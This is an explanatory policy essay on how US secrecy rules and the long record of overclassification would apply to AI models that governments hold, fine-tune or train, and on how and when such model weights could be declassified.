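# Overclassification and the declassification of AI models held by governments

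## What state-held AI models are and how secrecy rules reach them

A state-held AI model is one that a government has built, adapted or keeps a copy of, whoever first trained it. US policy is now to put frontier models, the most capable ones that AI companies sell, on the government's secret computer networks. Some US agencies also want to train models on secret data or build their own. Under these plans, AI models could be classified, which means that an official formally decides that disclosure would damage national security. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. Declassification reverses the decision. Agencies have long overclassified information, meaning that they classify things that do not meet the standard, set the level too high, or keep the secret too long. Most of what outsiders can learn concerns the United States, because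 it publishes more of its secrecy rules and statistics than other governments do.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that runs it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines weights as "the learned parameters of trained models". To train a model, the developer starts with arbitrary numbers, has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After this has been repeated over trillions of words, further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Nobody can tell what an individual weight stands for by looking at it,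 so a weights file has no readable lines for a censor to black out, as a paper document does.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised body of material, such as medical records or intelligence reports. It produces a new weights file that keeps most of the model's old abilities and adds some new ones. The file may also contain pieces of the new material, since models sometimes memorise passages and can repeat them.

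An AI model can read a report without learning from it. When an analyst pastes a classified report into a model's input and asks for a summary, the model's weights do not change, so the secret is in the record of the conversation rather than in the model. US practice long followed this distinction. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote in describing a Pentagon plan to change the practice that models could read classified data but not learn from it.

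Control over a model also depends on who has the file. Most people send questions over a network to a company that keeps the weights on its own machines and can update, restrict or withdraw the model. Someone who has the file can run the model on a machine with no outside connection, copy it, fine-tune it, or train away its refusals, all without the company's permission. Some arrangements fall in between. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud so that staff could ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to its *SandiaAI chat*. This is more private than an ordinary subscription, but it is still a hosted service.

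Because a model's weights are a single file, a government can secure them quite thoroughly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Being a single file would also make weights easy to release, at least mechanically, since one upload would be enough. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that anyone with access to the weights can work out some of the methods that produced them, so publishing a model may reveal some algorithmic insights too.

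### Three ways a government comes to hold a model

The simplest case is a commercial model copied onto a secret network. The best-documented example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on safety. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August Venado was on a classified network and running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The laboratory said the intended uses included studying ageing plutonium and safeguarding against biological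 threats.

The laboratory's announcement does not mention the weights, but Joshua Keating described their delivery in an April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. In May 2025, he wrote, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held o3's weights. Scientists at first used the model for a wide range of research. Moving Venado to the secure network then cut off a number of those projects, which is a large part of why the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons work and one for less sensitive science.

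There are other cases besides Los Alamos. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to the news site Breaking Defense. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

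Fine-tuning a model on secret data is a bigger step. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material. According to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the risk is that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become part of the models. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and planned to try the method on unclassified data first. These reports describe a plan and do not establish that any company has yet carried it out.

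The remaining case is a model that a government trains itself. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory have already used Venado to build a large model that predicts how and when materials will fail. The laboratory describes it as a possible basis for broader scientific models, but it is a specialised tool, far from a general-purpose frontier system. The laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes using the results of the laboratory's own experiments, including records of weapons tests, to train "frontier-class AI models" for military and scientific work. The laboratory's government affairs office produced the document to attract investment, so it is better evidence of the laboratory's aims than of its current capabilities.

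President Trump approved all three approaches on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the current US policy on AI for defence and intelligence, and replaced a Biden-era memorandum. It requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source products where they can, but may customise a model or develop one internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. They must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A model stored on a government machine meets this requirement more easily than one accessed as a service, although the memorandum does not require local storage.

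Two of the memorandum's provisions bear closely on secrecy. One gave defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" (closed-off networks with their own security rules). The other called for a classified annex within 90 days. The public text orders officials to share models between secret networks but contains no matching procedure for moving them out of those networks.

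For now the government mostly depends on models built by others. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence service, makes this point in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen writes that few customers buy more of this technology than the United States, which neither designed it nor could reproduce it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to close the gap between the models the public can use and those the government's own security workforce has. So a model copied onto a secret network may well be older than the one an ordinary subscriber uses.

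### The US rules in outline

Presidents, rather than Congress, set most US classification policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that executive orders usually determine who may classify information, which levels exist, who gets access, and how and when secrecy ends. Executive Order 13526 dates from 2009.

It sets three levels, based on how much harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak. Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Confidential for "damage", according to the copy published by the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

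That official is an original classification authority, someone with the power to decide for the first time that information is secret. The President and Vice President have this power, as do certain agency heads and the officials to whom they delegate it. An original decision might be that the range of a new missile is Secret.

Derivative classification applies such decisions to new material. An engineer who writes the missile's range into a new report must mark the report Secret, because it restates information that someone else has already classified. The engineer needs a clearance and some training but no original classification authority. Most classification is derivative, and this is the most likely way for a fine-tuned model to become secret. If the training material was Secret, a cautious employee may well mark the resulting weights Secret too, without anyone having asked whether the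 secrets can be extracted from them.

Employees often work from a classification guide, an agency's written list of what is classified in a programme, at what level, why and until when. A guide might list a missile's range as Secret for 25 years and its name as unclassified. In a programme that trains AI models, a single entry on weights could determine the classification of every model it produces.

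Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy rules under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act treats data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, as Restricted Data. Such data is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision, and stays secret indefinitely unless the government decides to declassify it. A model that Los Alamos trained on weapons test results might therefore be Restricted Data from its first day.

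### Classified networks, classified uses and classified models

News reports often don't distinguish between classified networks, classified work and classified models, which secrecy rules treat separately. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that US spy agencies run "their classified AI models" mainly on Amazon's cloud. The phrase could mean that any of the three is classified.

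A classified network is a computer system approved to handle information up to a certain level. Storing a public document on it, such as a newspaper article, does not make the document secret, and the same holds for a model. If an agency downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the file, the copy on its secret network contains the same numbers that anyone else can download. The network does make it harder to get a file off again, because security staff have to check that the file contains nothing secret, and they may prefer to leave it where it is. This hardly matters for an unaltered copy, since the original exists elsewhere.

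A classified use is secret work done with a model that need not be secret. MIT Technology Review reported that agencies have used Claude in classified settings to analyse targets in Iran. The questions and answers would ordinarily be secret, and sometimes so is the fact that an agency uses a model for a given task. None of this information enters the model's weights unless someone later trains the model on the records.

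A classified model, in the strict sense, is one whose weights are classified, either because an official has decided that disclosing them would do damage or because they contain information that was already classified. There is no evidence in the public accounts of Venado that o3 met this description. In the spring of 2025, anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could also use o3. OpenAI kept the model's weights private to protect a commercial product, and the government would have no right to publish them even if it declassified everything on the Los Alamos machine.

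### What is publicly known

It is unclear whether any government has formally classified the weights of a frontier model. Public accounts of US policy do not report a case, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because much of that policy is secret. The annex to NSPM-11 is classified. A separate US framework for handling frontier models before release was still unpublished in October 2026, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Other governments generally publish less.

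The existing reporting describes the government blocking the release of AI models, which is close to classifying them but distinct from it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. In the latest episode, the NSA was concerned that AI companies had made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Blocking a release leaves the model with the company and does not make its weights a state secret. Still, officials might want to classify a model that could help break widely used encryption, so blocking its release may not be far from classifying it. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* describes the NSA's new power to "classify" advanced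 models, but there the word means sorting them into a category, not making them secret.

When a government classifies a model's weights, how much the public loses depends on how the government got the model. If the government has a copy of a developer's model, the loss is small, because the developer keeps the original and can publish or sell it. If the government fine-tuned a public or commercial model, secrecy withholds only what the extra training added, though that may be the valuable part. If the government trained the model itself, there may be no equivalent outside government.

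## What the record of overclassification shows

US officials have complained for seventy years that the government classifies too much. In 1956 a Defense Department committee called the system "so overloaded" that it no longer properly protected the information that needed it. In 1957 a commission created by Congress said that overclassification slowed scientific and technological progress. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea 1998), a history written for Congress, reports that a Pentagon panel led by Richard Stilwell, a retired general, concluded in 1985 that too much information appeared to be classified and much of it at too high a level.

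The fullest diagnosis of overclassification came in March 1997 from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. If its explanation applies to AI models as well as paper documents, a classified model could stay secret long after the reason for secrecy is gone.

### The Moynihan Commission's diagnosis

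Congress set up the commission in 1994. Its twelve members came from both parties and included John Deutch, then Director of Central Intelligence, and a former head of the agency that runs US spy satellites. According to Relyea, they unanimously approved all 16 recommendations, so the criticism came partly from people who had run the system.

The Moynihan Commission's central idea, set out in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. The government has to publish ordinary regulations, which control what people may do, so people who dislike a rule can complain, lobby or sue. Secrecy controls what people may know, and as Moynihan pointed out in his *Chairman's Foreword*, nobody tells them what they may not know. The complaints and lawsuits that restrain other overregulation therefore rarely arise, and the commission expected the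 system to perpetuate itself unless someone outside it intervened.

In its chapter *Rethinking Classification*, the Moynihan Commission also described how needless secrets arise from day to day. It attributed 94 percent of classification actions between 1990 and 1995 to derivative classifiers, who apply earlier decisions to new material. About three million people in government and industry could do this, while fewer than 5,400 officials had the authority to make an original decision. Most derivative classifiers had little or no formal training, and some did not realise that they were classifying anything. Most agencies did not require them to put their names to their decisions.

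The rules required a classifier to check that information fell into a category eligible for classification, then judge whether disclosing it could reasonably be expected to cause damage. The Moynihan Commission found that people often skipped the second step and classified everything in the category. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it was under cover, although the memo would have been unclassified without the name. When commission staff asked at meetings why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

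The usual explanation for this behaviour is that officials can be punished for disclosing too much but not for classifying too much. The commission put more weight on the lack of accountability for needless secrecy than on the threat of punishment for disclosure. Most agencies did not assess derivative classifiers on the quality of their decisions, and classifiers had little reason to think hard about markings that no one could trace to them. Agencies also had few incentives to declassify old records and always had something more pressing to do. The commission treated sanctions for disclosure as one of the three supports of any secrecy system, but Moynihan complained that in practice "there were no sanctions for disclosure", and the commission noted that many leaks came from senior officials.

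Officials also benefited from secrecy. The Moynihan Commission observed that officials can increase their power by controlling the flow of information, and that some welcome the protection from outside scrutiny. Moynihan compared the government to a market in which agencies keep their secrets until another agency offers something in exchange. The explanation for overclassification therefore holds even if leakers rarely go to prison, because officials lose nothing by classifying a document unnecessarily.

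The commission's best-known claim is that a government keeps its secrets better when it has fewer of them. Guards, clearance investigations and employees' attention are limited, and people who see trivial material marked Secret stop taking the marking seriously. The commission supported this claim with arguments and examples. It did not, for instance, compare leaks from agencies that classify a lot with leaks from agencies that classify little.

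Moynihan's main example was VENONA, a US Army project that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. The Army and the FBI did not tell the CIA about it until 1952, and the project's official historians found no definitive evidence that President Truman ever knew. Soviet intelligence had learned of it from a US cipher clerk in 1948, but the government kept the messages from the public until 1995. Moynihan quoted the same historians, who defended the early secrecy on the grounds that military leaders during the Korean War would have thought any code-breaking advantage too valuable to give up, but that defence does not apply to the four decades that followed.

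The commission's vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest, was warier of openness. In the *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, he warned that hasty, bulk declassification would inevitably reveal how US intelligence works, and perhaps some of its sources. He held that the duty to protect informants carries at least as much moral weight as the public's claim to openness. He still supported the recommendations and later sponsored the bill that would have put them into law.

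### What became of its proposals

The commission wanted Congress to pass a statute because each new president could rewrite the executive orders that set most secrecy rules. Some officials who disliked an order waited for the next one. Under the statute proposed in the *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, officials could classify information only where there was a "demonstrable need", and would have to weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Classification would end after ten years unless the agency recertified the information based on current risks. After 30 years, all information would be released unless disclosure would demonstrably harm an individual or a continuing government activity. A National Declassification Center would coordinate the work.

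Four of the commission's members introduced the statute in Congress in May 1997 as the Government Secrecy Act: Moynihan and Jesse Helms in the Senate, and Lee Hamilton and Combest in the House. The majority and minority leaders of the Senate became cosponsors. In June 1998 a Senate committee approved a rewritten version with a sharper test. According to Relyea, it allowed an official to classify information only if the harm reasonably expected from disclosure outweighed the public interest in disclosure. The existing rules required officials to judge the harm but not to weigh it against anything. Officials applying the Senate test to an AI model that could help both weapons designers and medical researchers would have to count the medical benefit.

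The bill defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", and one of the objections Relyea lists is that this was ambiguous and too broad. The Senate version also barred courts from reviewing decisions, so the executive branch would have been weighing the public interest against its own. Some opponents could argue that secrecy belongs to the President as commander in chief. Supporters replied that Congress had already legislated on nuclear secrets and intelligence sources without constitutional trouble. In July 1998 the bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, but it never became law.

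Parts of the other proposals exist in weaker forms. Executive Order 13526 sets a default of ten years when an official cannot name an earlier date for declassification, but the official may initially choose up to 25 years and need not recertify the decision during that time. Automatic declassification at 25 years comes sooner than the 30 years the commission proposed, but it applies only to records of permanent historical value, and the government can exempt some of these at 25, 50 and 75 years. President Clinton had ordered this automatic declassification in 1995, before the commission reported.

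The National Declassification Center opened at the National Archives after President Obama ordered its creation in 2009. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) criticises the centre's lack of authority to release other agencies' records. The commission had not asked for that power either, and wanted the centre to follow agencies' guidance and leave the substantive decisions to them. So the proposal that came closest to adoption took the least control away from the agencies. About twenty years after the commission's work, a witness told Congress that most of what it recommended "never happened", according to testimony published on Unredacted, a blog about government secrecy.

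### Later critics and the search for an incentive

After the September 2001 attacks, critics had a new argument against overclassification. The Moynihan Commission had worried mostly about how secrecy affected the public and historians. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and reported in 2004, was concerned that secrecy stopped agencies from sharing intelligence with each other. It found that officials risked punishment for sharing information and gained little by it, and that nobody was held responsible for the long-term harm of overclassification.

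Some of the 9/11 Commission's own records were still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's stated wishes, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). They include a 7,000-word summary of what the President's daily intelligence briefings reported about al-Qaeda, and transcripts of 17 interviews with the President, Vice President, senior officials and experts. The board, which advises the President and Congress, again made overclassification a focus of its work in 2025.

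Congress responded to the 9/11 criticism with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The Act left the classification rules to the President but required agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to evaluate twice whether the agencies were following those rules.

A year later, Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, set out the incentive explanation most fully in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*. They argued that almost every pressure on an official favours classification: fear of the consequences of a leak, office habits, the convenience of marking everything the same way, and sometimes the wish to hide an embarrassment. To counter these pressures, they proposed that classifiers explain their decisions on a short electronic form, that inspectors spot-check the results, that repeat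 offenders face consequences, and that employees who successfully challenge a decision get a small cash award.

Others doubted that agencies would change without pressure from above. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board called for a steering committee led by the White House, arguing that bureaucracies tend to preserve the status quo. In 2023, after investigators had found classified papers at the homes of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mike Pence, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Classification Reform Act and the Sensible Classification Act. The Classification Reform Act would have charged agencies according to how many secrets they produced and spent the money on declassification. Another bipartisan bill followed in 2024. In September 2026 Harper revived the idea of a charge, set at 10 percent of each agency's spending on classification. At that time, executive orders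 still governed nearly all secrecy apart from nuclear information.

The incentive explanation is convincing because people who worked inside the system kept arriving at it independently, under presidents of both parties. There is less direct evidence that changing the incentives changes the behaviour. One of the few examples comes from the Moynihan Commission. Staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and defence advisers, had to certify whether each internal email needed to be classified before sending it. A former official thought this had helped to reduce classification there. That is one person's impression of one office, but other offices could easily try the same rule.

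### What the latest inspections found

The best recent official evidence is the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ISOO sent it to the President in August 2025 and published it that September. It appears to be ISOO's latest annual report.

During the year, inspectors visited five agencies and read 161 classified documents. They found errors or discrepancies in about 55 of them (34 percent). The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" as the reason for classification without listing them. Other documents named the wrong classifier or source, or gave the wrong duration.

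Most of these are marking errors, which are not the same as overclassification. A report on a secret weapon can lack its source list and still need to be classified, and a correctly marked report can contain nothing that would harm anyone. An incorrect duration is closer to overclassification because it may keep a document secret for too long, but it may also be too short. ISOO's inspectors check whether documents are over- or underclassified, but their published results give no separate figure for either.

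Marking errors can still make later release harder. If a document has no source list, a reviewer decades later may not be able to tell which earlier decision made it secret, or whether that decision still stands. An AI model's weights file marked "multiple sources" would likewise be very hard to review if there were no record of which secret datasets went into its training.

The 161 documents are also a poor sample of the government's secrets. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' classified information and produced little of their own, and the inspectors had trouble finding enough documents to read. One agency had reported creating hundreds, but most were email replies and forwards. In the 1990s the Defense Department and the CIA accounted for more than 80 percent of all classification, so the error rate at these five agencies is weak evidence of the rate at the agencies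 most likely to hold a classified model.

ISOO's findings on classification guides are more worrying for models. The office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, and found defects in eight. Two did not give a classification level for each item. One did not properly specify when secrecy should end. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or were so vague that they left the decision to the person using the guide, according to ISOO. Nine guides are a tiny share of the total, since the Defense Department alone had more than 2,000 in the 1990s, but one faulty entry can produce many faulty markings. An engineer whose guide is vague about model weights has to guess their classification level and has good reason to choose a higher one.

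Good classification guides do not help if employees don't read them. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed. None of the four people there with original classification authority had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

In March 2025, the two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested an assessment of the Pentagon's classification and declassification policies. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) responded in December with a review of information security policies and a summary of seven of its earlier reports. The document was marked Secret, and the public version is redacted.

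### Why nobody knows the rate

Officials and legislators have given very different estimates of how much classification is unnecessary. The Moynihan Commission collected most of the estimates in the table below, and Moynihan himself added Senator John Kerry's.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO's director, 1982 | About 5% of documents reviewed | Documents that clearly did not merit classification |
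| ISOO, 1992 | 1.5% wrongly classified and 1.7% questionable | Nearly 11,000 documents, judged by the rules of the time |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | Roughly 90% | Material that would lose its classification under a new system the staff proposed |
| Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, 1991 | 90% | McDaniel's own judgement of how much classification did not legitimately protect secrets |
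| Senator John Kerry, 1993 | All but 100 or 200 pages of thousands of documents | Whether files on prisoners of war and missing soldiers still needed classification |

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. ISOO asked whether documents met the existing standard, which is broad. The House staff asked how much would stay secret under a much narrower one. Kerry looked at old files, many of which may have deserved protection when they were new. Even if only 3 percent of documents are wrongly classified when they are written, most documents could be needlessly secret thirty years later.

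Overclassification would be hard to measure even in a study limited to one question, because damage from disclosure is a prediction and experienced officials disagree about it. Harper notes that the State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may then insist that it stay secret. An outside researcher cannot take a random sample of classified documents, and an inspector who can may well share the assumptions of the people who classified them.

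The government does not have a reliable count of its secrets. In 1995 agencies reported about 3.6 million classification actions, a figure the Moynihan Commission called "extremely rough". An action might produce a one-page memo or a report hundreds of pages long. Moynihan asked whether the country could really have created 400,000 secrets that year whose disclosure would cause exceptionally grave damage, but that figure counted Top Secret markings. Nearly 95 percent of them were derivative, and many presumably repeated the same secrets.

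By 2017 the reported totals had reached 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. ISOO then stopped publishing government-wide counts because agencies' data were so inconsistent. Any current rate of overclassification therefore relies on estimates of both the total number of secrets and the number that are needless. The Moynihan Commission thought attempts at a precise figure might be futile, and no later work has shown otherwise.

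The evidence supports the view that overclassification is common and persistent. Even the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), whose past estimates were among the lowest, told the President in August 2025 that it was one of several "longstanding systemic issues". But the evidence does not justify applying any particular percentage to a new kind of secret such as an AI model.

### Whether the record carries over to AI models

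The main reason to expect overclassification of models is that the same agencies would classify them, using the same kinds of guides and still facing no penalty for classifying too much. Officials may feel even more pressure to be cautious with models than with documents. Releasing a harmless memo by mistake rarely matters, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, and the official who approved the release would be easy to identify.

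Software could make the habit harder to break. President Clinton's 1995 order abolished an old marking that let the originating agency decide when secrecy would end, but the NSA delayed reprogramming its computers to save money. More than a year later, nearly every NSA intelligence report that the Moynihan Commission's staff examined still carried the marking. A training system that automatically stamps each new model with the classification level of its training data would create a similar default that would take effort to change.

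On the other hand, the record mostly concerns millions of routine documents, such as emails, slides and memos. A frontier model is rare and expensive, so senior officials would know that it existed. Its origins would be easy to trace, so derivative classifiers would largely lose the anonymity that protects them from being held accountable. People inside government, such as military units that wanted a useful model, might also push for less secrecy. In the mid-1990s the intelligence agencies moved an estimated 95 percent of one type of satellite system's imagery from a tightly restricted category to Secret, so that many more soldiers could use it. A similar change for a model would put it on more government computers without giving the public any access.

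Senior attention does not guarantee openness, however. The closest precedent in the Moynihan Commission's report is the special access programme, a project with tighter controls than ordinary Top Secret work. The Pentagon had about 150 such approved programmes in the mid-1990s, many of them costly weapons projects, and a committee of senior officials reviewed each one every year. The committee looked carefully at cost, schedule and performance but did not always examine the special security measures. Some critics thought its members were too senior to know the details. Leaders overseeing a classified model might likewise review its performance and cost without considering whether it still needed to be secret.

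The 9/11 records and VENONA both suggest that documents are not released just because they are few and well known. A handful of famous documents can stay classified for decades while prominent people ask for them. Outsiders at least know to ask for those documents, but they may not know that a particular classified model exists.

The record probably applies better to AI models if many of them are classified. If the government has three or four, officials are likely to decide on each one deliberately, so past error rates for documents would be a poor guide. But current US policy calls for wide use of AI across national security agencies and lets them customise it. If offices fine-tune hundreds of versions for particular tasks, most will get their classification from a guide or a software default, much as reports do now, and the incentive explanation would fit quite well.

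Even for the few large models, the record gives reason to worry that secrecy will last too long. Moynihan thought that technological secrets "do not stay secret long", because someone else has the same idea. An official could be right to classify a model for an ability that no public model has. If a public model acquires that ability two years later, the original reason no longer applies. Someone still has to notice and reopen the decision, and agencies have seldom rewarded anyone for doing that.

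## Deciding whether to classify a model, and until when

The official who first classifies a model also decides much about how it could later be declassified. They must identify the harm that disclosure would cause, and a later reviewer will ask whether that harm is still likely. The official also chooses when the classification ends, and employees apply these decisions to later versions of the model.

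In August 2026, Executive Order 13526 still governed decisions about whether to classify a model and for how long. On 3 August, ISOO (2026) issued a notice under the order about which agencies may exempt records from automatic declassification. Two weeks later, its director, Michael Thomas, signed new appeal procedures under the order and explained them in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

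### Applying the tests to a weights file

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an original classification authority classify information only if it passes three tests. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. Its disclosure must also meet the damage standard, and the official must be able to identify or describe the harm.

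A model that an agency trains itself easily passes the ownership test. So does a version that a company fine-tunes for an agency under contract, because the company produced the new weights for the government, though it may still own the original ones. If the company's staff think their work should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide.

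An unaltered commercial model is much harder to classify. OpenAI built o3 for its customers, so the government could classify it only by claiming to control it. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originated o3. The safeguards against vendor interference that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 give the government some control over how its own copy runs, but OpenAI still decides who else gets the weights.

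The subject test rules out very little. Its list of subjects includes weapons systems, intelligence methods, codes, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". A general-purpose model that can write software and answer chemistry questions touches on several of these.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the damage test. An official might reason that someone with the weights could recover informants' names from the reports used in fine-tuning, or that a foreign navy could use the model to find US submarines. A later reviewer can check whether either is still true, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the model is "highly capable". The official need not write the expected damage on the file, however. The marking needs only a concise reason that cites the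 subject category, so a reviewer in 2040 might find a category and no explanation. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls "damage to the national security" a vague phrase and wants Congress to have a task force define it strictly.

The results differ for each kind of model:

- **A commercial copy.** If the developer has already published the weights, disclosing the government's identical copy does no further damage. If the developer keeps them private, disclosure might help a rival country a great deal, but the model would probably still fail the ownership test.
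- **A fine-tuned model.** The damage could come from secrets in the training material or from a new ability. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign governments' information does damage, so using an ally's intelligence reports in training would make secrecy more likely.
- **A model the government trained itself.** The subject matters most. A Los Alamos model that predicts how ordinary steel cracks might do no damage if released, while one that predicts how plutonium ages in a warhead probably would.

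An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. If the doubt is only about the level, the official must choose the lower one. These rules ought to help with AI models, because experts often can't be sure what a model has memorised or what it could do in other hands. But the rule on whether to classify gives nobody a right to go to court. It also appears in the part of the order on original decisions, and an employee who marks a model derivatively has to respect what an earlier official decided.

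The order's definition of derivative classification includes putting classified information into a new form. A model that can reproduce a secret report clearly does this, but it is less clear that a model does so if training on secret reports gave it only a general skill, such as telling a tank from a lorry in a satellite image.

Under the order, when classified information is a small part of a document, the writer should put it in a separate addendum where practicable, which limits the spread of secrecy. Similarly, some fine-tuning methods store the changes to a model in a small separate file called an adapter. An agency could classify the adapter without changing the classification of the original model.

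Officials can also classify a model whose training data contained no secrets. They may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't and that connection meets the usual tests for classification. A model that combined thousands of public shipping records to predict submarine patrols might qualify.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so an agency could not lawfully classify a model to protect the company that sells it. Officials also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". That rule should protect a paper on why neural networks learn, even if a weapons laboratory paid for it. It protects the weights of a frontier model less, because an official could usually name a military use for something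 so general.

### How long the secrecy lasts

The official must set a date or event that ends classification, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. The default term is ten years, and the maximum is 25. Only information that would clearly reveal a human intelligence source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can get a longer initial term.

Derivative classification can delay a model's declassification, because a document that draws on several classified sources takes the longest classification period among them. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on 1,000 secret reports in 2027. If 999 of them are declassified by 2035 but the last stays secret until 2050, the model also stays secret until 2050. If a single report would identify an informant, the model could remain secret even longer. Leaving out the reports that stay secret longest might allow the model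 to be declassified many years earlier with little loss of performance, but someone would have to think of this before training began.

A fixed date is simple because it ends classification without anyone having to judge whether the danger has passed. But officials can choose 25 years at the start, or later extend a ten-year period to 25 years if the information still meets the tests for classification. They may also be able to prolong classification by retraining the model. For documents marked from a classification guide, the 25-year limit runs from the origin of each document, so an agency that retrains its model every year may be able to start a new 25-year period each time.

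Fixed declassification dates also suit AI poorly because the technology changes so quickly. A language model classified for ten years in 2016 would have stayed classified until 2026, even though it would predate the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. For other models, ten years might be too short. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may still be dangerous after that.

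Declassifying a model after a particular event, rather than on a fixed date, can follow the reason for secrecy more closely. For example, an official might classify a model until another developer publishes one of equal ability. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) gives some reason to think this would often happen in well under ten years. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Forrest, a lawyer, expected other developers to match it soon, as they had matched earlier leading models.

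It is hard to define the event so that people can tell when it has happened. "Equal ability" could mean the same score on one test or on fifty, and a rival might match a model at writing code but not at analysing radar signals. A company might also offer an equal model as a hosted service while keeping the weights private, and officials could argue that this was less dangerous than publishing weights that anyone can alter. Outsiders cannot check at all if the test is secret, as Forrest expects of the benchmarks that the government will use to designate "covered frontier models" under a separate executive order of 2 June 2026.

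Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify identical or similar information. If a foreign laboratory published a model built from stolen US weights, the agency that held the original could still insist that its own copy was secret. Releasing a model that has memorised informants' names could also expose them, even if public models are equally capable.

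The best option is probably to end secrecy when an outside developer publishes weights that reach a stated score on a named public test, or after ten years, whichever comes first. In any case, the order sets the same time limits for declassification events as for dates. An agency would also need to assign someone to check the test results each year.

### A sample classification guide

Many of these choices are recorded in a classification guide. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, a guide must include levels, reasons, end dates and the name of the official responsible.

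The guide below is invented. It covers "Project Lantern", in which an agency fine-tunes a public model to find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The training data includes public code and the agency's secret list of flaws that manufacturers have not yet fixed. The official signs the guide on 1 March 2027.

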